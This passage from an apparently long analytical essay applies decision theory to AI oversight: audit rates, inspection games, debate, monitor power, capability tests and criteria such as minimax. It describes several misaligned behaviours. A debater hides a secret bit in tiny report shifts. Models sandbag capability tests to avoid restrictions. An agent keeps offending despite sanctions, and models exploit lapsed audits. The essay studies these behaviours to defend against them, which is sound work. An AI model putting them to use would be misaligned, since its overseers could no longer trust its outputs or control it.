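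Engels and colleagues then considered oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the stages' success rates, p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. Adding stages narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but creates more chances to fail. Two equally reliable stages, for example, would each have to succeed more than 72 per cent of the time to beat a single stage that succeeds 52 per cent.

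With the best number of stages and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a game about finding a hidden enemy), 10.0 per cent for the backdoor game, and 9.4 per cent for a simulated escape by an AI. The rates were lower at larger gaps.

Debate's lead comes almost entirely from its higher baseline. A judge who picks a side at random wins half the debates, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate's 51.7 per cent is only 3.4 per cent of the way from chance to certainty, so debate comes last when the scores are corrected for chance. The four games also involve different tasks, and none of them has a single adviser. Researchers would have to test all three methods on the same questions to find out whether debate dominates the other two across gaps in ability.

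### Correct verdicts that disclose too much

An overseer may care about what the debaters convey as well as the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can win with accurate arguments while also using them to convey information that doesn't belong in the task. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater could choose true evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance.

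Their mathematical example is a debate about a long computation with random steps. Alice reports the probability of each step's outcome, and Bob can challenge a report that is too far off. The rules have to tolerate small errors because honest estimates contain them too. Alice can use this tolerance to signal a secret bit by shifting every report slightly up for one value of the bit and slightly down for the other. No single report is far enough off for Bob to challenge it successfully, but together the reports disclose information about the bit. This information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until it approaches the full bit.

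The process can be slow, because the theorem that protects Alice's chance of winning requires a shift below 1/2,400 even in the most permissive case. If every step is a fair coin toss and Alice shifts the chance of heads by 0.0004, a reader who counts the heads would need about 6.25 million steps to guess the secret correctly 98 per cent of the time.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average deviation over recent reports. Averaging over 100 reports makes it possible to detect a persistent shift about a tenth as large, but it gives the judge more to check. If the loss counts disclosure of secrets, debate may not dominate the unaided judge even when both reach the right verdict, because a judge who reads no arguments can't learn a secret from them.

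### A single adviser who has to pass checks

In the experiments, the single adviser did badly because judges believed persuasive arguments for wrong answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol in which persuasion has no effect on the verdict. The judge can ask the adviser anything but accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. The judge rejects the claim if a check fails or time runs out.

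For each check, the judge needs an upper limit q on the chance that a false claim would pass if the judge carried out the check correctly. People make mistakes, so the judge also needs a lower limit c on the chance of carrying it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The judge starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/r after every passed check, and accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. The score is an e-value, like those used for thresholds chosen after seeing the data. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ, whatever the adviser says.

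Suppose a random test catches a false calculation half the time, and the judge carries out the test correctly 98 per cent of the time. This gives r = 0.51. If δ is 5 per cent, the score has to reach 20, which takes five passed checks. If the adviser also answers each question adequately 98 per cent of the time, a true claim passes all five with a probability of at least (0.98 · 0.98)⁵, or about 82 per cent. Lowering δ to 1 per cent requires seven passed checks, and this guarantee falls to about 75 per cent. On these guarantees, neither setting dominates, because the lower δ is better for false claims but worse for true ones.

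The protocol is useful only if the checks are strong enough. An organiser could review a conference schedule by picking a requirement at random, such as that no speaker has two overlapping sessions, and checking it against the records. If the schedule breaks only 1 of 20 requirements, each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the violation. Even an organiser who never made a mistake would need 59 draws to meet the 5 per cent limit, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements in turn.

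The published simulations used an AI model in place of the human judge, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks. The answers that the AI judge accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The case for the protocol is clearest for claims with an exact check, such as a mathematical proof that a proof assistant can verify. For these claims, the judge can rely on the check and doesn't need a second debater.

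## Audits, permissions and rewards as rules of control

Monitors and debates give an overseer evidence about a model. To act on that evidence, the overseer needs a rule for what the model may do and how often someone checks its work. Researchers have tested some of these rules on AI systems. Decision theory can show which rules are worth considering, with help from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for agents with private information and their own aims.

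### An audit rate for two possible models

Suppose an overseer audits a random share p of a model's cases. Each audit costs 10 and always finds and prevents any harm. Harm in an unaudited case causes a loss of 100.

An overseer audits each case with probability p and faces one of two possible models. The first can be deterred. It gains 1 if it misbehaves unnoticed and loses 9 if an audit catches it, so its expected gain from misbehaving is (1 − p) · 1 − p · 9 = 1 − 10p. When p is at least 0.1, this is not positive, so the model behaves and the overseer's only loss is from the audits, an average of 10p per case. At lower audit rates the model always misbehaves, and each unnoticed misbehavior adds a loss of 100, so the overseer's expected loss is 10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 90p. The second model cannot be deterred, so the expected loss is 100 − 90p at every audit rate.

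| Audit rate | Model that can be deterred | Model that cannot be deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

An audit rate of 10 per cent strictly dominates every lower rate, so an overseer can reject a rate of 5 per cent without judging which model they face. Between 10 and 100 per cent, no rate dominates another, because each extra percentage point adds 0.1 to the loss on the first model and takes 0.9 off the loss on the second. Mixtures of these rates produce losses on the same straight line, so they don't dominate any of these rates either.

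A suspicion score can improve on random audits, which are in effect a monitor with equal catch and false alarm rates. Suppose the overseer audits only the cases a monitor flags, and the monitor catches 60 per cent of bad cases with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A misbehaving model then faces a 60 per cent chance of an audit, more than enough to deter the first model. The losses are 10 · 0.01 = 0.1 on that model and 100 − 90 · 0.6 = 46 on the other, so this rule dominates every random rate up to 0.6.

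Audits that miss some harm have to be more frequent. If each audit finds only half of the misbehaviour it looks at, the audit rate needed to deter the first model doubles to 0.2. If audits find less than a tenth, even auditing every case won't deter the model.

At an audit rate of exactly 0.1, the first model is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, and the example assumes that it behaves. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume instead that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the auditor, and prove that a best audit policy may then not exist. Under that assumption, the same problem arises here if the overseer faces only the model that can be deterred. A rate of 0.11 works, 0.101 works with fewer audits, and 0.1001 with fewer still, but 0.1 fails. Every rate is then dominated by another, so none is admissible. In practice, the overseer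 can pick a rate slightly above the threshold.

### Sticking to the announced rate

These figures assume that the overseer keeps auditing a model that always behaves. Each audit costs 10 and finds nothing, so the overseer will be tempted to stop. Without a binding commitment, the overseer and the model are playing an inspection game, a kind of game Melvin Dresher studied in 1962 for arms control agreements.

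*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) compares the game with and without commitment. In both versions, the inspector inspects at the rate that leaves the other side indifferent, which is 0.1 in the audit example. With commitment, the model always behaves and the overseer loses an average of 1 per case. Without it, the model misbehaves just often enough to make auditing worthwhile. An audit adds 10 to the overseer's loss and prevents a loss of 100 if the model has misbehaved, so the model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases and the overseer's average loss rises to 10.

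Harsher penalties also help only if the overseer can commit. If the model loses 19 instead of 9 when caught, a committed overseer can halve its audit rate to 0.05 and its own loss to 0.5. An overseer that cannot commit also audits half as often, but the model still misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases and the overseer's loss is still 10.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern when the auditor is itself an AI system in training. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In their game, heavier penalties lower the equilibrium audit rate but don't change how often the audited model misbehaves, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

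Because training may never settle at that equilibrium, they adjust both systems' rewards during training. In their test, one language model either wrote code or declined the task, and another looked for bugs in the code. Wrong code fell from 62 per cent of the first model's responses, including those in which it declined, to 29 per cent by the end of training. With fixed rewards, the figure ended at about 60 per cent. On a separate set of problems, the adjusted rewards again led to fewer wrong answers, but the model also declined more tasks and solved fewer than one of the fixed-reward versions did. They trained each version only once.

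In *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and both sides know how many remain. If the inspector can commit to a strategy in advance, the other side behaves as long as any inspection is left, then commits a violation in every remaining period until it has made all those it intended. An overseer with a fixed number of audits should therefore avoid letting the model find out when none are left.

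### Models that punishment does not deter

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent, Anchor, that resembles the model in the last column of the audit table. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in a simulated society of AI agents and kept offending. Across all sanctioned agents, the median time from a sanction to the next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty.

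A single agent instructed to cause trouble shows that an overseer can't rule out such models merely because the penalties are severe, though it doesn't show how common they are. The result also suggests that deterrence depends on what an agent is trying to do. Penalties that change a model through training don't require it to fear anything, so they might work where sanctions within a task do not.

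### The nesting argument

A rule with more options can't be worse than a rule with fewer when the same person would choose under either rule, chooses well and can commit to the choice. That person can ignore the extra options. By the same reasoning, an overseer who reads more of a record can't be worse off under these conditions.

Having more policies to choose from may still bring no improvement. Das and colleagues compare audit rates fixed in advance with rates that respond to the reports of a large population of agents. Fixed rates are a special case of responsive ones. Under their assumptions, including that no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, the best responsive policy does no better than the best fixed one.

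Having more options can leave an overseer worse off. In the audit example, an overseer who can skip an audit after announcing the audit rate has one more option than an overseer who can't, but loses 10 per case instead of 1. The same can happen when the overseer hands the options to someone else, who may use them for other ends.

### Giving a biased monitor more power

Bergemann and colleagues study such a case, in which a human relies on a weak AI monitor to control a stronger AI system, the actor. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the actor sees it. If the actor takes action a, the losses are

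- (a − θ)² for the human;
- (a − θ − b)² for the actor;
- (a − θ − w)² for the monitor.

The actor would like to overshoot the right action by b, and the monitor would like it to overshoot by w. The monitor knows b, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning. The human can give the monitor one of three kinds of power:

- **Permission:** the monitor either lets the actor do as it likes or imposes the default action ½.
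- **Allowed actions:** the monitor picks any set of actions, and the actor chooses from it.
- **Rewards:** the monitor attaches any reward or penalty to each action.

Of the three powers, audits, permissions and rewards, each includes the one before it. Auditing alone is equivalent to setting permissions that allow every action, and forbidding an action is equivalent to attaching an unlimited penalty to it.

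With rewards, the monitor can get exactly the action it wants by charging the actor 2(b − w) for each unit of a. The actor then minimises (a − θ − b)² + 2(b − w)a, and so chooses a = θ + w. The monitor's loss is zero and the human's is w², whatever the actor's bias.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the actor's is either 0 or 0.3, values that Bergemann and colleagues also use. Their formulas give the following average losses.

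| Monitor's power | Human's loss, b = 0 | Human's loss, b = 0.3 | Monitor's loss, b = 0 | Monitor's loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Allowed actions | 0.003 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

More power is better for the monitor whether or not the actor is biased, as expected from the nesting argument. No kind of power dominates another for the human, because the ranking depends on whether the actor is biased. The human wants the monitor to leave an unbiased actor alone, since a monitor with more power pushes the actor towards the monitor's own bias. When the actor is biased, the monitor's corrections help the human more than the distortion they bring hurts.

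The monitor can misuse even a simple power of permission. It lets the actor with a bias of 0.3 go ahead, which results in a human loss of 0.090, although the default action would result in a loss of only 1/12, or about 0.083. Because the monitor shares part of the actor's bias, it rates the actor's choice as much better than the default.

The human's best choice depends on how likely the actor is to be biased. Permission is best below about 9 per cent, allowed actions between about 9 and 12 per cent, and rewards above that. A more biased monitor should have less power. An unbiased monitor has the same losses as the human, so the nesting argument holds for both.

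### A shorter list of rewards

The human can do better than any of the three by letting the monitor set rewards only from a list with one reward schedule for each bias the actor might have, so that choosing a schedule amounts to reporting the actor's bias. If the monitor reports b̂, the schedule subtracts 2b̂ from the actor's reward per unit of a, which cancels a bias of exactly b̂. An honest report therefore makes the actor choose θ.

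A monitor with a bias of 0.1 would prefer to report 0.2 when the actor's bias is 0.3, because the actor would then overshoot by 0.1, as the monitor wants. To prevent this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0. Bergemann and colleagues set the rewards for these actions so that an actor whose bias has been fully cancelled never gains by taking them, while an actor with some bias left sometimes does.

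For example, suppose the extreme actions are 1.6 and −0.6. After the false report, the actor's preferred action is θ + 0.1. When θ is above 0.9, that action exceeds 1, and the actor takes 1.6 instead. The monitor's average loss is about 0.030 from the false report and 0.010 from an honest one, so it reports honestly and the human's loss is zero.

With suitable extreme actions, the human reaches this best outcome for every bias of the actor and every bias of the monitor up to a known limit. The restricted list therefore dominates all three kinds of power in the table, even though it gives the monitor fewer options than unrestricted rewards do.

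The proof needs strong assumptions. The human must know a limit on the monitor's bias, and the monitor must know the actor's bias exactly. The extreme actions must be available, and the human must be free to set whatever rewards and prohibitions the schedules require. The actor must also respond to rewards exactly as the model predicts.

The human's loss depends heavily on how well the monitor knows the actor's bias. If the monitor makes an honest mistake and underestimates that bias by 0.1, the actor takes the action 1.6 in one case in ten, and the human's average loss rises from zero to about 0.051. If extreme actions are dangerous, few overseers would want to make them tempting in order to keep a monitor honest.

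### Testing before granting permissions

How well aligned a model must be depends on how broad its permissions are. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves that handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment when the human and the AI have different values but face the same distribution of problems. Handing over particular kinds of decision can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned, provided its information or abilities are sufficiently better than the human's. An overseer therefore has a reason to test a model and set its permissions based on the result, but a capable model can deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging.

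Bergemann and colleagues work out when such testing helps. A model of ability c can take any action up to c, and the overseer sets a cap on its actions. The losses for the human and the model are the same as before, and the overseer knows how the model's bias, b, varies with ability. The cap matters only when the model would otherwise exceed it, which happens when θ is between cap − b and 1. The best cap equals the average θ in that range, (cap − b + 1)/2. Solving for the cap gives 1 − b, so models with more bias need tighter caps.

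A weaker model might have an ability of 0.7 and a bias of 0.4, and a stronger one an ability of 0.9 and a bias of 0.1. Their best caps are then 0.6 and 0.9. Underperforming would only reduce the stronger model's freedom, and the weaker one can't fake a high score, so the overseer does as well as if they already knew which model they had.

If the biases are swapped, the best cap for the stronger model is 0.6, while the weaker one can have 0.7, which is the most it can do anyway. But the stronger model can underperform on the test to get the looser cap, so the overseer can't give it a tighter cap than the weaker model gets. If the two models are equally likely, the best rule is a cap of 0.7 for both, which the overseer could have set without a test.

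Testing helps the overseer as much as knowing the model would if bias falls as ability rises, but it is no better than a single cap for all models if bias rises with ability. If bias is highest at intermediate abilities, the best rule sets the same cap for a range of models and a looser one for the most able, whose scores show that they are well aligned.

The leading developers' safety policies attach stricter conditions to models that score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, which could give a capable model a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the ability. A model could also underperform without understanding the situation, because repeated selection could favour models that score low on such tests. The value of a capability test also depends on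 whether more capable models are better or worse aligned, which the overseer cannot learn from the test alone.

### Undominated rules when abilities are hidden

The best caps that Bergemann and colleagues find can depend on how common each level of ability is. In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) also find which rules remain when nobody knows those frequencies. In their model, only the agent knows which methods are feasible. It can hide a method but not invent one, and the principal can evaluate any method it reveals. A more able agent has every method that a less able one has, plus others. An overseer who relies on an AI system to propose ways of doing a task would be in the principal's position if they could verify each proposal.

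The principal commits to a rule that sets the outcome for each set of methods the agent might reveal. One rule dominates another if it is at least as good for the principal under every distribution of abilities and better under some. This means comparing the rules at each ability separately, as with possible models. Gan and Li take the criterion from Börgers and colleagues. *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) had used a similar one for a principal who doesn't know when an agent is likely to make a discovery.

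To describe the undominated rules, Gan and Li first work out what the agent would receive at each ability if the principal knew all its methods and chose the outcome she liked best. They call this the complete-information curve. The principal can punish concealment only with the methods she already has, so the curve never falls below the worst punishment those methods allow.

If an actual rule gave an agent less for revealing more ability, the agent would hide some of it, so the agent's payoff must never fall as its ability rises. A rule is undominated exactly when the range of abilities divides into intervals in which the agent's payoff either follows the complete-information curve or stays constant. There is at most one constant stretch for each stretch where the curve falls. At each ability, the payoff is no lower than the curve's lowest value at that ability or any higher one, and no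 higher than the curve's highest value at that ability or any lower one.

For each ability, the principal does best when the payoff is on the curve, and worse the further it is from the curve. She can follow the curve where it rises, but where it falls she has to hold the payoff steady, at first below the curve and then above it. Any other way of keeping the payoff from falling moves it further from the curve for some abilities and closer for none.

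In one of Gan and Li's examples, a sender always wants approval and a receiver wants to approve only good proposals. Suppose 30 per cent of proposals are good. Senders differ in the accuracy of their best test, and each can also run less accurate ones. If the receiver knew that a sender's best test was more than 70 per cent accurate, she would ask for it and approve whatever passed. Just above that level, about 42 per cent of proposals pass. A perfect test passes only the good 30 per cent, so a sender who had one would hide it.

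Under the undominated rules, the receiver approves nothing from senders at or below 70 per cent accuracy and promises all the others a single approval rate between 30 and 42 per cent. A higher rate suits a receiver who meets mostly weak tests, and a lower rate suits one who meets mostly strong ones. Promising everyone above the threshold 25 per cent is dominated by promising them 30. Rules that reward better tests with higher approval rates are also dominated. For example, promising 32 per cent to senders below 80 per cent accuracy and 38 per cent to the rest is dominated by promising 38 per cent to them all.

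Sandbagging has the same structure. The best cap for each model corresponds to the complete-information curve, and the overseer can use that cap only where it rises with the model's ability.

### When less oversight is safe

The rules so far limit a model from outside. *The Oversight Game* instead examines when an AI agent's wish to act without supervision is a good sign. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the human, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. A human who oversees can replace the action or shut the system down, but only if the agent has asked.

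The main theorem requires the game to be a Markov potential game. In such a game each player's expected total reward, or value, has two parts:

- the agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's policy;
- the human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy.

Φ is the same in both. The theorem also requires that the human's separate term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking and acts on its own, so it doesn't apply if the human benefits from the questions themselves.

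Under these conditions, if the agent gains by acting on its own in a situation where it could have asked, the human doesn't lose. Suppose the agent gains 2 by not asking. The human's policy hasn't changed, so neither has the agent's separate term, which means Φ must have risen by 2. The human's separate term hasn't fallen, so the human gains at least 2.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If some pair of policies is completely safe, then at least one safe pair has the lowest possible oversight cost, and neither side can reduce that cost by changing only its own policy while keeping the system safe. In a small simulated world with lava added after the agent's original training, the two sides learned to avoid the lava entirely while cutting their interventions from about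 50 to 28 per cent of steps. A second experiment used realistic tool-use tasks, but language models played both the agent and the human.

The guarantee weakens if the agent's and the human's rewards are only nearly the same. Suppose each reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the agent gains by not asking, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 4, which is 400 times κ.

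The audit example can't meet the potential-game condition when the overseer can't commit to a policy in advance. If the model misbehaves, the overseer gains by auditing. The model then gains by behaving, the overseer gains by stopping the audits, and the model gains by misbehaving again. In a potential game each of these four moves would have to raise Φ, but they return the players to where they started, where Φ has its original value. If a model's interests conflict with the overseer's in this way, its preference for less oversight is not evidence that less oversight is safe.

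## Choosing among methods that do not dominate one another

Dominance often leaves more than one method to choose from. In the earlier examples, it doesn't rule out any audit rate from 10 to 100 per cent, or decide between monitors whose curves cross. In the table of invented risks, it leaves four of the six methods: the action monitor, the action-and-reasoning monitor, debate and blocking everything. Statisticians and economists have proposed several criteria for choosing among the remaining methods, but the three best known each lead to a different choice in this table.

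### Three criteria and three choices

Minimax ranks methods by their highest risk alone. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does the same after subtracting the lowest risk that any method achieves on each model. Those lowest risks are 10 on the transparent model, 30 on the persuasive one and 50 on the quiet one. The third criterion averages each method's risks under a prior, which here gives the three models probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent.

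| Method | Highest risk | Regret on each model | Highest regret | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewer | 70 | 30, 15, 20 | 30 | 43.5 |
| Action monitor | 60 | 20, 0, 10 | 20 | 33 |
| Action-and-reasoning monitor | 60 | 0, 20, 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Monitor reading a summary | 60 | 14, 12, 10 | 14 | 29.4 |
| Debate | 60 | 8, 4, 10 | 10 | 23.8 |
| Block everything | 50 | 40, 20, 0 | 40 | 50 |

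The best choice is blocking everything under minimax, debate under minimax regret, and the action-and-reasoning monitor under the prior. Allowing mixtures of methods changes only the choice under minimax regret. An overseer who uses debate 15 times in 22, the action-and-reasoning monitor 5 times and blocking twice has a regret of about 9.1 on every model.

A fourth criterion, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each method's best and worst risks and ignores everything in between. It selects blocking if the weight on the best risk is below one fifth and the action-and-reasoning monitor if the weight is higher. It never selects debate, because debate's strength is that neither of its risks on the first two models is very high.

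### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor compared such criteria by the general principles they obey. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, gave the first version of this analysis, and the published version followed in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the axioms. Besides requiring a complete and continuous ranking, they say, in terms of oversight:

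- **Symmetry:** the names of the models and methods make no difference.
- **Domination:** a method with a lower risk on every model ranks higher.
- **Row adjunction:** adding a method does not change how the existing ones rank against each other.
- **Column duplication:** listing the same model twice makes no difference.
- **Convexity:** tossing a coin between two equally good methods is at least as good as using either.

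If every model allows the same range of losses, minimax is the only criterion that satisfies all of these axioms. Milnor's proof shows in three steps that only a method's highest risk matters. Symmetry and row adjunction imply that the order of a method's risks is irrelevant. Column duplication then implies that the number of models producing each risk is also irrelevant, which leaves only the highest and lowest risks. Finally, convexity implies that the lowest risk is irrelevant too.

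The condition about ranges matters here because the quiet model's risks in the table run from 50 to 70, and no method has a risk above 50 on the other two. Puppe and Schlag show that when one state is always worse than the others, a criterion that ignores that state also satisfies the axioms, so they no longer single out minimax. This remains true if the ranges share a single value, such as 50. If the losses in the table were the only possible ones, an overseer could therefore accept all of Milnor's axioms, disregard the quiet model and choose the action monitor, whose highest risk on the other two is 30. In such cases the axioms don't overcome the usual objection to minimax, which is that it bases the choice entirely on the worst state, however little anyone can do about it.

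Minimax regret avoids some of this, because it counts only the part of a loss that a better choice would have avoided. But it violates row adjunction, because adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose someone offers the overseer a detector specialised in persuasive reasoning, with risks of 60, 10 and 70 on the three models. Its highest regret is 50, so the overseer rejects it. But the detector lowers the minimum risk on the persuasive model from 30 to 10, which raises debate's regret there from 4 to 24. The action monitor's highest regret is still 20, so the overseer, who had preferred debate, now prefers the action monitor, even though they rejected the detector.

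Regret does satisfy a weaker axiom, under which adding a method doesn't change the ranking of the existing ones unless the new method is the sole best on some model. A dominated method is never the sole best, so adding one can't cause a reversal. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses reversals caused by adding options to identify decision makers who perceive ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without known probabilities. A defender of regret could add that a new option changes what the overseer gives up by choosing an old one. This argument is harder to accept when the overseer can change the ranking just by listing different methods.

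Ranking methods by their average risk under a prior satisfies row adjunction, and it never prefers a dominated method if the prior gives every model a nonzero probability. But it requires probabilities, and an overseer may have no evidence for them. The Laplace rule gives every model the same probability. For the risks in the table, it picks debate, but its choice depends on how finely the overseer divides up the models. If the overseer splits the transparent model into three kinds with the same risks, the rule picks the action-and-reasoning monitor. Splitting the persuasive model into four kinds instead makes the rule pick the action monitor, and splitting the quiet model into five makes it pick blocking.

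The economist Ken Binmore regards this as fatal to the Laplace rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that every plausible criterion has the same problem. To prove this, suppose method A has losses of 1 and 2 on two models, and method B has losses of 2 and 1. By symmetry they are equally good. If the second model is listed twice, A's losses become 1, 2, 2 and B's become 2, 1, 1. If duplication makes no difference, A and B are still equally good. A third method, C, has losses of 1, 1, 2. By symmetry C is as good as B, and therefore as good as A, even though C dominates A.

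No criterion satisfies every desirable condition, and they fail in different ways. According to Gustafsson, minimax, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret all violate weak dominance, and minimax regret also violates row adjunction. The Laplace rule's ranking of methods depends on how the overseer divides up the models. A prior based on evidence is less sensitive to this choice, since an overseer who splits one model into two can also split its probability between them.

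### Repairing minimax

Milnor's domination axiom applies only when one method is better than another on every model. Minimax can therefore choose a method that another weakly dominates. If the table also included a rule that blocks all but a few plainly safe tasks, with risks of 45, 45 and 50, minimax would treat it as equal to blocking everything, because both have a highest risk of 50. But the new rule weakly dominates blocking everything, because it has lower risks on the transparent and persuasive models and the same risk on the quiet one.

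*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) gives a similar example from economics. A firm that decides never to build a costly public facility can't lose money, so minimax allows that decision. The firm could instead build only when every resident values the facility highly. It would still never lose money, and it would make a profit when it builds.

The paper repairs minimax by giving the decision maker an ordered list of beliefs instead of a single prior. The first belief ranks the methods, the second only breaks ties that the first leaves, and so on. Three increasingly strict conditions on the list produce three criteria:

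- If the first belief covers only the models on which the chosen method does worst, the result is ordinary minimax.
- If every model must also appear somewhere on the list, the result is minimax restricted to admissible methods.
- If models on which the chosen method does worse must always come earlier, the result is leximin, which compares the highest risks, then the second highest, and continues until it finds a difference.

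The last two equivalences need a finite list of methods.

Blocking everything passes the first condition, because an overseer certain of the quiet model could choose it. It fails the second because the transparent and persuasive models, once they appear anywhere on the list, break the tie in favour of the new rule.

Leximin matters when several admissible methods share the lowest worst risk. Suppose a looser rule also lets through tasks with reassuring reasoning, for risks of 35, 48 and 50. Neither rule dominates the other, and both have a highest risk of 50. An overseer whose second belief favours the transparent model could choose the looser rule. Under leximin, the overseer must instead compare the second-highest risks, which are 45 for the stricter rule and 48 for the looser one (on the persuasive model), and choose the stricter rule. Its risk is 10 higher than the looser rule's on the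 transparent model and 3 lower on the persuasive one.

In Kambhampati's models of selling goods, the strictest criterion leads to efficient outcomes, but with public facilities it can be extremely wasteful. Suppose each of 100 residents values a facility at either 1 or 0, and building it costs 50. If 90 residents value it at 1, building creates a surplus of 40. Yet under the only plan that satisfies the strictest criterion, the chance that the firm builds is below 1 in 1,000. When so many residents want the facility, no single resident can change an efficient decision, so none has a reason to admit to a high value and pay more. The firm would therefore lose money when the facility is most useful, and a plan that gives priority to the firm's worst cases avoids this by almost never building. The result depends on these incentives and doesn't carry over directly to oversight, but it shows that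 a worst-case criterion can still lead to very wasteful choices after dominated options are removed.

### Using a set of priors

An overseer may know too little to settle on one prior but enough to reject some. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares criteria that use a whole set of priors. Two of these, E-admissibility and maximality, start by removing dominated methods. E-admissibility, developed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, then keeps a method if it is best under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, from the statistician Peter Walley, keeps a method unless some single rival is better under every prior in the set.

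Suppose the overseer believes only that the transparent model is at least as likely as the persuasive one and that the quiet model has a probability of at most one half. The overseer can then rule out the action monitor, which beats debate only if the persuasive model is more than three times as likely as the transparent one. The overseer can also rule out blocking everything, because debate's average loss is at most 43 under these priors. Debate and the action-and-reasoning monitor remain under either criterion. If the overseer then learns that the transparent model is more than twice as likely as the persuasive one, only the action-and-reasoning monitor remains.

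Troffaes points out that both criteria leave fewer options as beliefs become more definite, but may still leave more than one. An overseer who has to choose can apply minimax to the priors instead of the models. Under the first set of beliefs above, debate's highest average loss is 43, against 45 for each of the two monitors, so this criterion picks debate. The criterion is equivalent to ordinary averaging if the set contains a single prior, and to minimax over the models if it contains every possible prior.

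Maximality is more lenient than E-admissibility. If the shorter list has only the reviewer and the three monitors, the quiet model is ruled out, and the transparent model's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, then the summary monitor is never best, so it is not E-admissible. But it does better than the action monitor at 0.7 (29.4 against 30) and better than the action-and-reasoning monitor at 0.3 (36.6 against 38). No single rival beats it throughout the range, so it is maximal. Choosing between those two monitors with a fair coin does beat it throughout, so the summary monitor is maximal only because maximality compares methods one at a time.

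### Planning for the worst model or for the likely ones

Some alignment researchers plan for bad cases. Paul Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* describes looking for training methods that would work even in the worst case, and rejecting a proposal after finding one plausible story in which it fails. This approach is appealing partly because a researcher can often find such a story without waiting for experiments on future models. *AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, takes a related approach and tests safety measures on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them.

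The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case for averaging in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so a person following minimax would take the tedious job, however safe flying is. Harsanyi thought reasonable people weigh outcomes by their probability.

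The table shows that choosing a method by its worst case can raise the average loss. For the overseer with the 80, 10 and 10 per cent prior, blocking everything has an average loss of 50, compared with 19 for the action-and-reasoning monitor. Blocking has a lower loss only on the quiet model, where the difference is 10. That difference would have to exceed 320 for blocking to have the lower average loss. Averaging can therefore account for a catastrophe, but only if the overseer assigns it a size and a probability.

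Worst-case planners can reasonably reply that the model may not be a draw from a fixed distribution. A capable model trying to avoid oversight will look for cases the method handles badly, and training against a monitor can push a model toward those cases even if it isn't trying to avoid oversight. Past frequencies are then a poor guide to future losses. If the model's aims are exactly opposed to the overseer's, minimax is the right criterion for the game between them.

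That reply supports planning for the strongest response a model could plausibly make, but not adding every conceivable model to the list. Suppose the overseer adds a model that defeats all six methods, even a complete block, giving each a risk of 100. Minimax then ranks all six as equal, including the unaided reviewer. Leximin would set that model aside and go back to blocking everything. In practice, worst-case planning depends heavily on the limits the planner has already placed on the model's abilities. *AI Control* sets such limits by assuming that a weaker model is available and can be trusted.

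*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) combines the two approaches. A buyer's expert has a detailed estimate of a supplier's costs, but a sceptical authority has to approve the contract. The expert shortlists the contracts with the best worst-case guarantee, then picks the one that does best under the estimate. When only the supplier's costs are uncertain, the result is the expert's preferred contract with a minimum quantity added, which protects the buyer if high costs are more common than expected. Kambhampati's strictest criterion would break ties among the shortlisted contracts by comparing them in successively less bad cases, rather than by the expert's estimate.

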